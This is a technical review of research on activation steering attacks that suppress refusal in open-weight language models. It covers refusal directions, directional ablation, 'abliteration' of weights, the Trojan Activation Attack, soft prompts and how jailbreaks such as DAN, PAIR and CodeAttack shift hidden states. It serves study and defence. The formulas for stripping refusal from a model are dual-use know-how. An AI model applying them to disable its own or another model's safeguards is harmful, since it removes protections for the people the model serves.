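# Activation steering attacks on open-weight language models

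## How changing hidden states can stop a model from refusing

An activation steering attack makes a language model stop refusing harmful requests by changing the numbers the model computes while it runs. The attacker does not have to reword the request or train the model further. Because the attacker needs access to the model's internals, the attack mainly concerns open-weight models such as Llama 2, Qwen and Gemma, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A company that offers its model only through a website or programming interface keeps the weights on its own machines, so outsiders can do little more than send text to the model.

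Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, some of it harmful. They then train it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones. This later training changes how the model responds but doesn't necessarily delete what the model learned earlier, and steering attacks exploit this by suppressing refusals.

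### Hidden states and the refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state, also called an activation, is its list at a given layer. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it, so the hidden state is a running sum of the starting values and everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token.

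A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in that space, and there is a cheap way to look for one: run the model on prompts that have some property and on prompts that lack it, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract one average from the other. A vector that someone then adds to hidden states to push behavior one way is a steering vector. For refusal, the two groups are harmful and harmless requests:

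r = (average hidden state on harmful requests) − (average hidden state on harmless requests)

This r is the refusal direction. Averaging removes what is specific to a single request, such as its topic or wording, and keeps what separates the groups as a whole. The name may not be accurate, since the groups differ in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that their vectors might equally represent "harm" or "danger".

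An attacker can use r in two ways. Activation addition shifts every hidden state x by the same amount:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets the strength and the sign. A positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α pushes it away. Directional ablation instead removes whatever amount of the direction a hidden state happens to contain:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length one. The product r̂ᵀx is a single number, the component of x along the refusal direction. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives a vector, which the formula subtracts from x.

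A toy model with two-dimensional hidden states shows how ablation differs from activation addition. Let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a harmful request produces the state (2, 1). Its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2r̂ = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component is 0. An attacker who uses activation addition has to guess how much to subtract. Subtracting 3r̂ overshoots, giving (0.2, −1.4), with component −1. If a harmless request produces the state (4, −3), with component 0, ablation leaves it unchanged, but subtracting 3r̂ moves it to (2.2, −5.4), with component −3.

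The toy model makes ablation look better than it is, because harmless states in real models rarely have a component of 0. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) points out that typical hidden states often lie far from the origin, so a component of 0 doesn't naturally correspond to "no refusal". If harmless requests in the toy model averaged a component of 5, ablation would move both harmless and harmful states to a value the model rarely produces. The paper proposes removing the component and then adding back the harmless average. In one recurrent model, plain ablation produced gibberish, while the corrected version produced readable text.

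Ablation also has a permanent form. The residual stream is a sum, so it contains nothing along r̂ if none of its terms does. Every term comes from some part of the model that writes to the stream, such as the table of starting values or the output matrix of a layer. Replacing each such matrix W with

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

and treating any constant terms in the same way stops the model from ever writing along r̂. In the toy model, a layer that used to write (2, 1) would now write (0.8, −0.6). Arditi and colleagues show that this edit is mathematically equivalent to ablating every hidden state at run time. The edit is abliteration, and its practical attraction is that the result is an ordinary model file, which runs without any special code.

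### From steering sentiment to suppressing refusal

Steering began as a way to control the mood and topic of generated text, not as an attack. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Activation Addition. The researchers ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued another prompt. After the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult and the steered one a declaration of love. Steering GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, toward weddings raised the share of completions that mentioned them from about 2% to more than 90% in the best configuration. The method needed only one pair of prompts and no training, but none of these tests involved refusal.

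Later that year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) combined steering with methods for reading concepts from hidden states in *Representation Engineering*. Besides addition and projection, they used a conditional operation that amplifies whatever component a hidden state already has along the steering vector. Their result closest to an attack came from an experiment on emotion. Llama-2-13B-Chat complied with none of 500 harmful instructions, either unsteered or with a sadness vector added, but it complied with all of them when a happiness vector was added. The researchers had derived the happiness vector from short scenarios meant to evoke emotions, not from harmful requests, so a vector can evidently disable refusal without being a model's representation of refusal.

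The same techniques can strengthen refusal. Under an automated prompt attack, Vicuna-13B refused 16% of harmful instructions. When Zou and colleagues used the conditional operation to amplify the model's internal signal of harmfulness, it refused 83%, but the share of harmless instructions it followed fell from 98% to 92%.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of one. The refusal vector came from 408 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4 had generated, each with a refusing and a complying answer, by comparing hidden states at the letter of the chosen answer. On 50 new questions in the same format, Llama 2 7B Chat gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.74. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.42, and adding it raised it to 0.89. Steering had almost no effect when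 the model wrote its own answers. GPT-4 scored how far each of these answers amounted to a refusal, on a scale that runs to 10, and the average was 4.60 with the vector subtracted, 4.62 without steering and 4.62 with the vector added. Larger multiples of the vector degraded the text, which made it hard to strengthen the effect.

One plausible reason is that the vector came from the point where the model picks an answer letter, and picking the refusing option in a test may have little to do with how a model begins a reply. Arditi and colleagues later took their vectors directly from harmful and harmless requests, and did suppress refusal in long answers. Panickssery and colleagues had already suggested using their method for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They reasoned that if a small change to the hidden states can trigger a behavior, the behavior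 may also appear in deployment.

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeated the multiple-choice test on models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at every size. They suspect that safety training has already pushed these models close to maximum refusal, which leaves more room in the other direction. Steering also had less effect on the larger models. Their fitted curve gives peak effects of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08, in order of increasing model size. But the curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three models, so the close fit is no evidence for its shape. They also left stronger vectors to future work, and larger models may just need stronger vectors.

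### The Trojan Activation Attack

*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024) turned steering into an explicit attack on other people who use the model, rather than a way for the attacker to get answers for private use. An attacker who cannot afford to retrain an open-weight model inserts steering vectors into it, then publishes the compromised model through a web service or a model-sharing site. The attacker never changes users' prompts, so users have no altered text to notice. The attack works with any prompt and does not need the secret trigger phrase that the word "trojan" often implies.

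Wang and Shu built the vector by comparing the target model's hidden states with those of a "teacher", usually a version of the model without safety training, and averaging the differences. They added a multiple of the vector at run time, which is also activation addition. They tested the attack on truthfulness, toxicity, bias and harmfulness. For harmfulness, they used AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, and counted refusals. They also compared their results with those of PEZ, AutoPrompt and GCG, which search automatically for adversarial prompts. GCG looks for a string of characters to append to a request.

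| Share of AdvBench requests refused | No attack | Steering | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81.92% | 1.73% | 2% | 4% | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B | 75.58% | 48.27% | 16% | 65% | 99% |

Steering did about as well as the best prompt attack on Vicuna, but much worse than GCG on Llama 2. This comparison is rough because Llama 2 refused 99% of requests under PEZ and only 75.58% under no attack, which makes little sense unless the figures come from different set-ups. Which model appears more vulnerable to steering also depends on the prompt format. When the prompts offered a choice between two answers, steering cut Llama 2's refusals from 75.96% to 23.08%, but Vicuna's only from 95.58% to about 54%.

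Counting refusals has a more basic problem. Wang and Shu detected refusals by looking for stock phrases of apology, so any answer without such a phrase counted as a success for the attacker, however useless it was. They report that many answers were of little use. For example, a steered model complied with a request for code to write spam emails, but the result was plainly poor, and they suspect that the steering vector itself made it worse. Vicuna's refusal rate of 1.73% therefore does not imply an attack success rate of 98%, if that term means the share of harmful requests that a judge says the model actually fulfilled.

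### What the attacker changes

Security researchers usually sort attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, calls an attack black-box if the attacker only exchanges text with the model, gray-box if the attacker also sees limited signals such as token probabilities, and white-box if the attacker has the parameters, architecture and gradients. The white-box category includes steering and several methods that have little else in common with it, so sorting by what the attacker changes separates them better.

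| What the attacker changes | How | Where the change lives |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Rewords the request or appends text | In the text, which others can reuse |
| The input embeddings | Feeds in vectors that no words produce | In the input to a locally run model |
| The hidden states | Adds or removes a direction at run time | In the software that runs the model |
| The weights, by projection | Deletes the refusal direction from the matrices | In the model file |
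| The weights, by training | Continues training on chosen examples | In the model file |

Input embeddings are the lists of numbers that tokens become before the first layer. Ordinary text can produce only the embeddings in the model's vocabulary, but someone who runs the model can feed in any numbers. Researchers call such an input a soft prompt. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) left the weights frozen and optimized a soft prompt until the model began its answers with agreement. On Llama 2 7B, one soft prompt fitted to a quarter of a set of harmful requests succeeded on 93.6% of the rest, while fine-tuning, or further training, reached 88.8%. The comparison was not quite equal, because the soft prompt learned from requests in the same set as the test requests and the fine-tuned model learned from other data. Schwinn and colleagues also did not check whether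 the answers were correct, so the same doubt applies here as to the Trojan Activation Attack.

A soft prompt changes only the model's input, which every layer then processes, while steering changes hidden states partway through the computation. A model can therefore resist soft prompts but remain vulnerable to steering. *Steerable by Design* (2026) found this in a small model that had learned to follow control signals during its initial training. The model kept over 90% of its score for following those signals when attacked with soft prompts that blended real tokens. But adding vectors to its residual stream weakened that control about as much as it weakened control that researchers had added after training.

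Changing hidden states requires control of the running software as well as a copy of the weights. *Activation Surgery* (2026) lists settings where an attacker would have both, such as a personal computer, a self-hosted server or a customized system in which engineers already record hidden states. Training a model to stop refusing takes more preparation. Fine-tuning requires examples of harmful answers and many rounds of optimization, whereas abliteration, as Arditi and colleagues note, requires only a list of requests. *Leveraging Association Context Retrieval in Knowledge Editing to Build White-Box Attacks* (2026) describes another way to edit the weights, adapted from a technique for editing a model's stored knowledge.

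Researchers classify these attacks differently. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) groups changes to hidden states and changes to weights as "model tampering", and contrasts both with attacks on the input. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, separate fine-tuning attacks on the weights from attacks on internal representations. Abliteration is hard to place in any such scheme because it edits the weights to do exactly what ablation does to hidden states.

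Wang and Shu suggest checking that a model carries no additional files before deploying it. For someone who downloads a model from a stranger, this check could expose an added steering vector, but it would miss abliteration, which changes the weights without adding a file. To detect abliteration, a defender would have to compare the weights with the developer's originals.

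## Whether refusal depends on one direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction that controlled refusal. Ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They describe this direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". The experiments show that one direction is enough to control refusal, but they don't rule out other mechanisms. A model could have several and still stop refusing when an attacker removes one direction.

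### The evidence for a single direction

For each model, Arditi and colleagues averaged hidden states over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens that the chat format places between the user's instruction and the model's reply. From these averages they obtained many candidate directions and kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate requests without changing much else. The refusal direction is therefore the most effective candidate they found, and it does not capture everything the model computes about refusal.

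"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested the effect of ablating the direction, which means removing it from a model's activations, on 100 harmful requests. The answers were checked for stock phrases of refusal, and a separate classifier checked them for harmful content. The unmodified models refused nearly all the requests. Ablation reduced refusals and produced harmful answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, in a test of 100. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

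Another test used abliterated models and 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own judge. The attack success rate depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation.

| Abliterated model | Attack success with the default system prompt | Without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
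| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the system prompt, so the right-hand column, which gives results without one, is the better guide to what an attacker can do. The left-hand column, with the system prompt, helps test whether refusal depends on one direction. An abliterated model cannot write along its refusal direction, yet a system prompt lowered the attack success rate on Llama-2 70B from 62.9% to 4.4%. If most of the failed attacks ended in refusals, the model must have another way to refuse. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety rules and Qwen's doesn't, but further tests suggested that this doesn't fully explain why system prompts affected the two model families differently.

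Abliteration changed scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, by at most 1.4 percentage points in the largest model of each family. In the same models, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, so lost caution may explain part of the drop. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say that the direction may have no simple meaning.

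### How several directions can share one control

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They required that adding a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it unlock harmful answers while leaving harmless ones alone. They found whole regions of directions that met both requirements. These regions are cones, which contain every vector of the form

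r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

where the vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another. All the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. Five is not an exact count, because some directions in the larger cones worked poorly, especially in small models.

A toy model shows how each of many directions can control refusal. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and later layers produce a refusal whenever the coordinates add up to more than 4. A harmful request gives (3, 3), with a sum of 6, and a harmless one gives (0, 0). Ablating the direction (1, 0) from the harmful state leaves (0, 3), and ablating (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). The sum is 3 in both cases, so refusal stops. Ablating (0.6, 0.8), which lies between them, leaves (0.48, −0.36), with a sum of 0.12, so refusal stops again. Adding five times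 any of these directions to the harmless state brings the sum to at least 5 and causes a refusal. A researcher who tested only one of them would find it both necessary and sufficient for refusal, even though ablating it might leave half of the original sum.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because a model's later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the one obtained by averaging, but ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. The two directions could therefore act through the same mechanism. To rule this out, they looked for directions that could each be ablated without changing the strength of the others at any layer. They found several, each less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed more refusals, and eventually worked better than ablating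 the averaged direction. Combining averaged directions from different layers did not produce this improvement.

This is good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, although the search may have made the mechanisms look more alike than they are. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized all the directions towards the same example answers, which they had produced by steering with the averaged direction.

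### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that lack information, need an ability the model doesn't have, or treat the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were close to 0. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing information or abilities.

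Yet steering along these different directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. The test used 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At the main strength tested, Gemma refused 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, therefore rose about as much as refusal of harmful ones. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. Those from requests that treat the model as a person led to reminders that it isn't human, and those from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

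Part of this agreement results from strong steering, because models that refuse almost everything have almost the same refusal and over-refusal rates whichever direction they are steered along. The similar trade-off that Joad and colleagues report at weaker strengths is more informative. The direction for incomplete requests also controlled refusal poorly in Qwen, leaving the refusal and over-refusal rates at 50% and 47%, about where they started.

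Ablation gave less uniform results. The table shows how many previously refused prompts the models stopped refusing after Joad and colleagues ablated a direction.

| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of refusal (range over 11 kinds) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| A mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The toy model can reproduce this asymmetry with a third coordinate. A harmful request then gives (3, 3, 3), with a sum of 9. Adding five times any one axis to a harmless state still causes a refusal, but ablating one axis from the harmful state leaves a sum of 6, which is above the threshold. Ablating the direction that mixes all three axes equally reduces every coordinate to zero. Several signals can therefore contribute to one decision, and ablating a single well-chosen direction can remove them all. Other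 coordinates that don't affect the sum could shape the wording of the refusal.

Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of active features. A core set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to a style or subject.

The single-kind directions may also have failed because of how they were computed. Joad and colleagues used only 32 prompts of each type per direction, so the averages may have kept topic-specific features that a mixture would cancel out. Even their direction for general safety refusals worked on only 1.8% of the prompts in Gemma, which is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' results and with Joad and colleagues' own finding that ablating a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. The success of the mixed direction is therefore stronger evidence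 for a shared control than the single-kind failures are for separate mechanisms.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by harmfulness. Hidden states at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between these directions was only about 0.1.

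Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone do not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, the answer was "No" when neither direction was added. Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

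Zhao and colleagues report that a model asked whether a request to make a bomb was harmful normally answered "Certainly", but answered "No" when they added the refusal direction. If the direction encoded a judgment about harm, adding it should not make bomb-making look safe. The result makes more sense if the direction promotes words that express refusal, whatever the question.

A reader of the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may work in this shallow way, and left open whether models represent declining as a concept at all. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between types of risk than refusal directions do, which is consistent with various signals of harm feeding a more general refusal signal.

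*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the token that ended the instruction explained the readings along the harm direction. If harmful prompts tend to end differently from harmless ones, a direction measured at the end of the instruction may partly track punctuation or final words. The question about harm is a useful check, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that only tracked endings would change the answer.

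### Refusal in other languages

If the refusal direction promotes refusal words, it isn't limited to English ones. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested machine-translated requests in 14 languages. Ablating a direction taken from English prompts raised compliance with harmful requests across these languages. Directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also transferred, with compliance near or above 90% in most cases.

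Yoruba was the exception, because the models often failed to refuse in Yoruba even without an attack. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 1.9% in English. Gemma 2 9B complied with about 57% in Yoruba. Ablating the English refusal direction raised Gemma's rate to 87%, and adding the direction instead lowered it to 28%. So the direction still controls refusal in Yoruba, but harmful requests in that language often fail to activate it.

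Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. On a standard measure of how distinctly two groups cluster, Llama scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But separation by this measure cannot fully explain the failures, because Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German despite scoring lower there than in Yoruba (0.32).

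In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of three models in 18 languages. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Hindi and Swahili, the classifiers could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even under conditions where attacks often succeeded. The hidden states apparently contained the information but didn't reach far enough along the refusal direction to cause a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers' performance fell close to chance in late layers, so the information was weak there. A classifier's success shows that the information is present but doesn't establish that the model uses it.

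### What jailbreak prompts do to hidden states

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around refusal. Writing one requires no access to the model's hidden states, but the prompt still changes them. Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix, a meaningless-looking string appended to a request, in Qwen 1.8B. They compared 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The signal along the refusal direction stayed high with random suffixes but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one.

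An adversarial suffix may suppress the refusal direction partly through its effect on attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction. With the suffix added, they drew more on the suffix, and their contribution fell. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from one suffix in one small model.

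Zou and colleagues had found what looks like the opposite in Vicuna-13B. They applied a handwritten jailbreak or an adversarial suffix and could still use the model's hidden states to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy, even though the suffix usually got past the model's refusals.

Separating harmfulness from refusal could reconcile these results, since a suffix might suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong. Zhao and colleagues observed this pattern for some jailbreaks. The two results also conflict less than they seem to because Zou and colleagues measured accuracy, which can stay high even if the harmfulness signal weakens considerably, as long as the signal is still stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

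Later work on Vicuna suggests that jailbreaks do weaken the harmfulness signal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts. Successful jailbreaks lowered the signal in most of the models tested, with the largest drop in Vicuna 13B. But the jailbreaks that lowered it most were not the most successful. A role-play prompt that succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen 14B lowered it relatively little. Jailbreaks also change how a prompt ends, so some of the drop may reflect the final token rather than harmfulness.

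In a second experiment, Ball and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks work by weakening the harmfulness signal. They averaged the change that each type of jailbreak makes to hidden states, then subtracted this vector while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. In Vicuna 13B, only 2.3% of them still worked. When the researchers first removed the harmfulness component from the vectors, 48% still worked, so that component accounted for much of the effect. In MPT 7B, removing it raised the success rate only from 4.5% to 6.6%.

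Jailbreaks also differ from one another. *HARC* (2026) compares three:

| Jailbreak | How it works | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harmfulness signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Asks the model to play an unrestricted character | Suppressed | Intact |
| PAIR | Uses another language model to rewrite the request | Active | Suppressed |
| CodeAttack | Presents the request as a programming task | Suppressed | Suppressed |

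Under DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong once the model had begun its answer, apparently too late to change it. PAIR succeeds while the refusal signal is active, which is evidence against the view that jailbreaks work only by suppressing the refusal direction.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) finds that adversarial suffixes shift a model's hidden states towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets before the model writes anything. This suggests that the suffixes don't work by making a request look innocent. However, the concept labels are the researchers' interpretations of directions, so they are only suggestive.

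Multiple-choice format can have a similar effect on refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, in both open and multiple-choice form. For open questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused, the cosine similarity between its hidden states and the refusal direction was 0.11–0.12. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The main cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter, which cut the probability of opening with a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05.

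When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that most promoted answer letters, the probability of a refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Competition from these heads therefore explains only part of the suppression, and the evidence from Qwen3 8B was weak. The finding may help explain why the refusal vector that Panickssery and colleagues took at answer letters barely affected free-form text.

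## Side effects of steering, and the risk from models that no longer refuse

Developers also steer models for ordinary reasons, such as changing the tone or language of their answers, and this can accidentally weaken refusal. The happiness vector that made Llama-2-13B-Chat comply with harmful instructions was an early example. Two studies from 2026 measured how large the effect can be, but their explanations of its cause conflict.

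### Refusal lost by accident

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested steering vectors that have no meaning. They drew 1,000 random directions for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and added each one to the hidden states while the model answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. With a random vector, Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%. The researchers put the overall increase at 1–13%, depending on the model and the prompt. Compliance also varied by subject, with Llama complying with 13% of requests involving fraud or deception but 0.1% of those for sexual content. Another language model judged the answers and counted gibberish as safe, so broken text did not inflate these rates.

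The same researchers then steered Llama with features from a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has a direction in the model's hidden states, and people can often recognize what it responds to, such as Python code or mathematical reasoning. Adding a feature's direction is therefore a popular way to push a model towards a chosen subject or style. A feature for Portuguese had its intended effect on Llama, but it also led it to comply with a harmful request it had previously refused. Across 1,000 features and all 100 requests, Llama complied 4.6% of the time, the same rate as with random vectors.

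Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke refusal on at least one request. This is less alarming given that each feature had 100 chances, and at the average success rate of 4.6% a typical feature would succeed four or five times. A bigger problem for developers is that the most effective features had innocuous labels such as "brand identity". One that represented modal verbs broke refusal on 35 requests. Success on one request also did little to predict success on others, so developers can't easily list the features to forbid. Korznikov and colleagues found that an attacker can combine random vectors that each work on a single request into one that works on many. They also got past a production model's refusals through a public interface that lets customers steer it, so accidental loss of refusal can also happen in models that aren't open-weight.

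Vectors that developers build for a particular trait can do far more damage. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built the vectors with the multiple-choice method of Panickssery and colleagues. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

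Most of the large changes appeared when Li and colleagues combined steering with a simple jailbreak prompt, such as an instruction never to apologize. On plain harmful requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. In one exception, steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and to 80% with one.

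### Whether the refusal direction explains the loss

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap with the refusal direction. They compared each steering vector's cosine similarity to that direction with the vector's effect on attack success under one of the jailbreaks. In five of the six models, similarity explained 85–91% of the variation between vectors. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction, such as those for sycophancy and self-awareness, made attacks succeed more often, and vectors that pointed along it made them fail. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, similarity explained only 2% of the variation. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Li and colleagues also removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, which reduced the vectors' effect on attack success. This is better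 evidence than the correlation because it tests the cause directly.

Korznikov and colleagues concluded the opposite about their own vectors. The harmful sparse-autoencoder features had almost no similarity to a known refusal direction, and steering had much less effect late in the model's computation. The researchers infer that steering disrupts the process by which the model arrives at a refusal, instead of cancelling an existing refusal signal.

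Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of vectors. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so the typical cosine similarity between a random vector and the refusal direction is about 1/√4096, or 0.016, which is too small to plausibly explain the loss of refusal. A sycophancy vector, by contrast, comes from comparing answers that go along with the user with answers that don't, so it probably captures something about refusal too. Both accounts can therefore be right, with strong steering in any direction occasionally breaking refusal and steering against the refusal direction breaking it much more often.

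A near-zero similarity to the refusal direction doesn't prove that a vector works through a separate mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles to each other can interact in later layers, so a random vector might weaken the refusal signal there. Researchers could check this by measuring the signal in those layers after a random vector has stopped the model from refusing.

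It is also unclear how model size affects steering. Among Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a given similarity to the refusal direction had a larger effect on attack success in the larger models. Ali and colleagues found that steering had less effect on larger Llama 2 models, but they measured the probability of multiple-choice answers. If a model is close to its threshold for refusing, a small change in its activations could still change its behavior a great deal.

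### Unreliable vectors and collateral damage

Steering vectors also do not reliably have their intended effect. According to Li and colleagues' review of earlier work, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed that the effects vary widely and carry over poorly to unfamiliar inputs. Later studies found vectors that often had no effect or worked only on certain types of task, and some researchers questioned whether steering was better than an instruction in the prompt.

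One suspected cause is averaging: if the differences between pairs of examples point in many directions, their average describes none of them well. Another likely cause is the fixed size of the shift. If a model refuses once some internal signal passes a threshold, the same shift will change its answers to borderline requests but not to the clearest ones.

Stronger steering can make a model comply with more harmful requests, but it eventually damages the model. Llama's score on the MMLU exam fell by less than 1% at the moderate strength Korznikov and colleagues used for their main test, but scores deteriorated when they steered harder. For a single request about bomb-making, harmful compliance in Llama rose to 18% under the strongest steering, while in Falcon3 7B it peaked at 3% and then fell as the answers turned into nonsense. An attacker who steers at random therefore has a narrow range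 of useful strengths, and a developer who steers for style can't assume that a model with a good exam score still refuses harmful requests.

Abliteration's side effects become part of the model file. Arditi and colleagues found only small changes on most benchmarks, but benchmarks cover a limited range of behavior. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a study in which abliterated models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had never triggered refusals. Someone who uses such a model for advice or forecasting could get skewed answers without seeing any connection to safety training.

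Automated abliteration tools check how much an edit changes first-token probabilities in replies to harmless requests, to limit damage to the model. Young tested edited models on knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming, and found that a small change in these probabilities did not guarantee a small loss of ability. The tools also measure success imprecisely, by counting stock refusal phrases. These counts differed from a separate judge's by an average of 7 percentage points per model. People who download an abliterated model therefore learn little from the tool's scores about how capable it still is or how often it will comply.

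### Why compliance is not competence

Abliteration removes a model's refusals but adds no knowledge, so it can help an attacker only with tasks the model was already able to do but refused. On tasks beyond the model's ability, it replaces a refusal with a bad answer.

In security tests, a model may comply with a harmful request but fail to carry it out well. In one experiment that Young cites, removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, abliterated programming models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into code, but their size limited how often they succeeded. Similarly, the spam code that Wang and Shu obtained from their steered model was poor.

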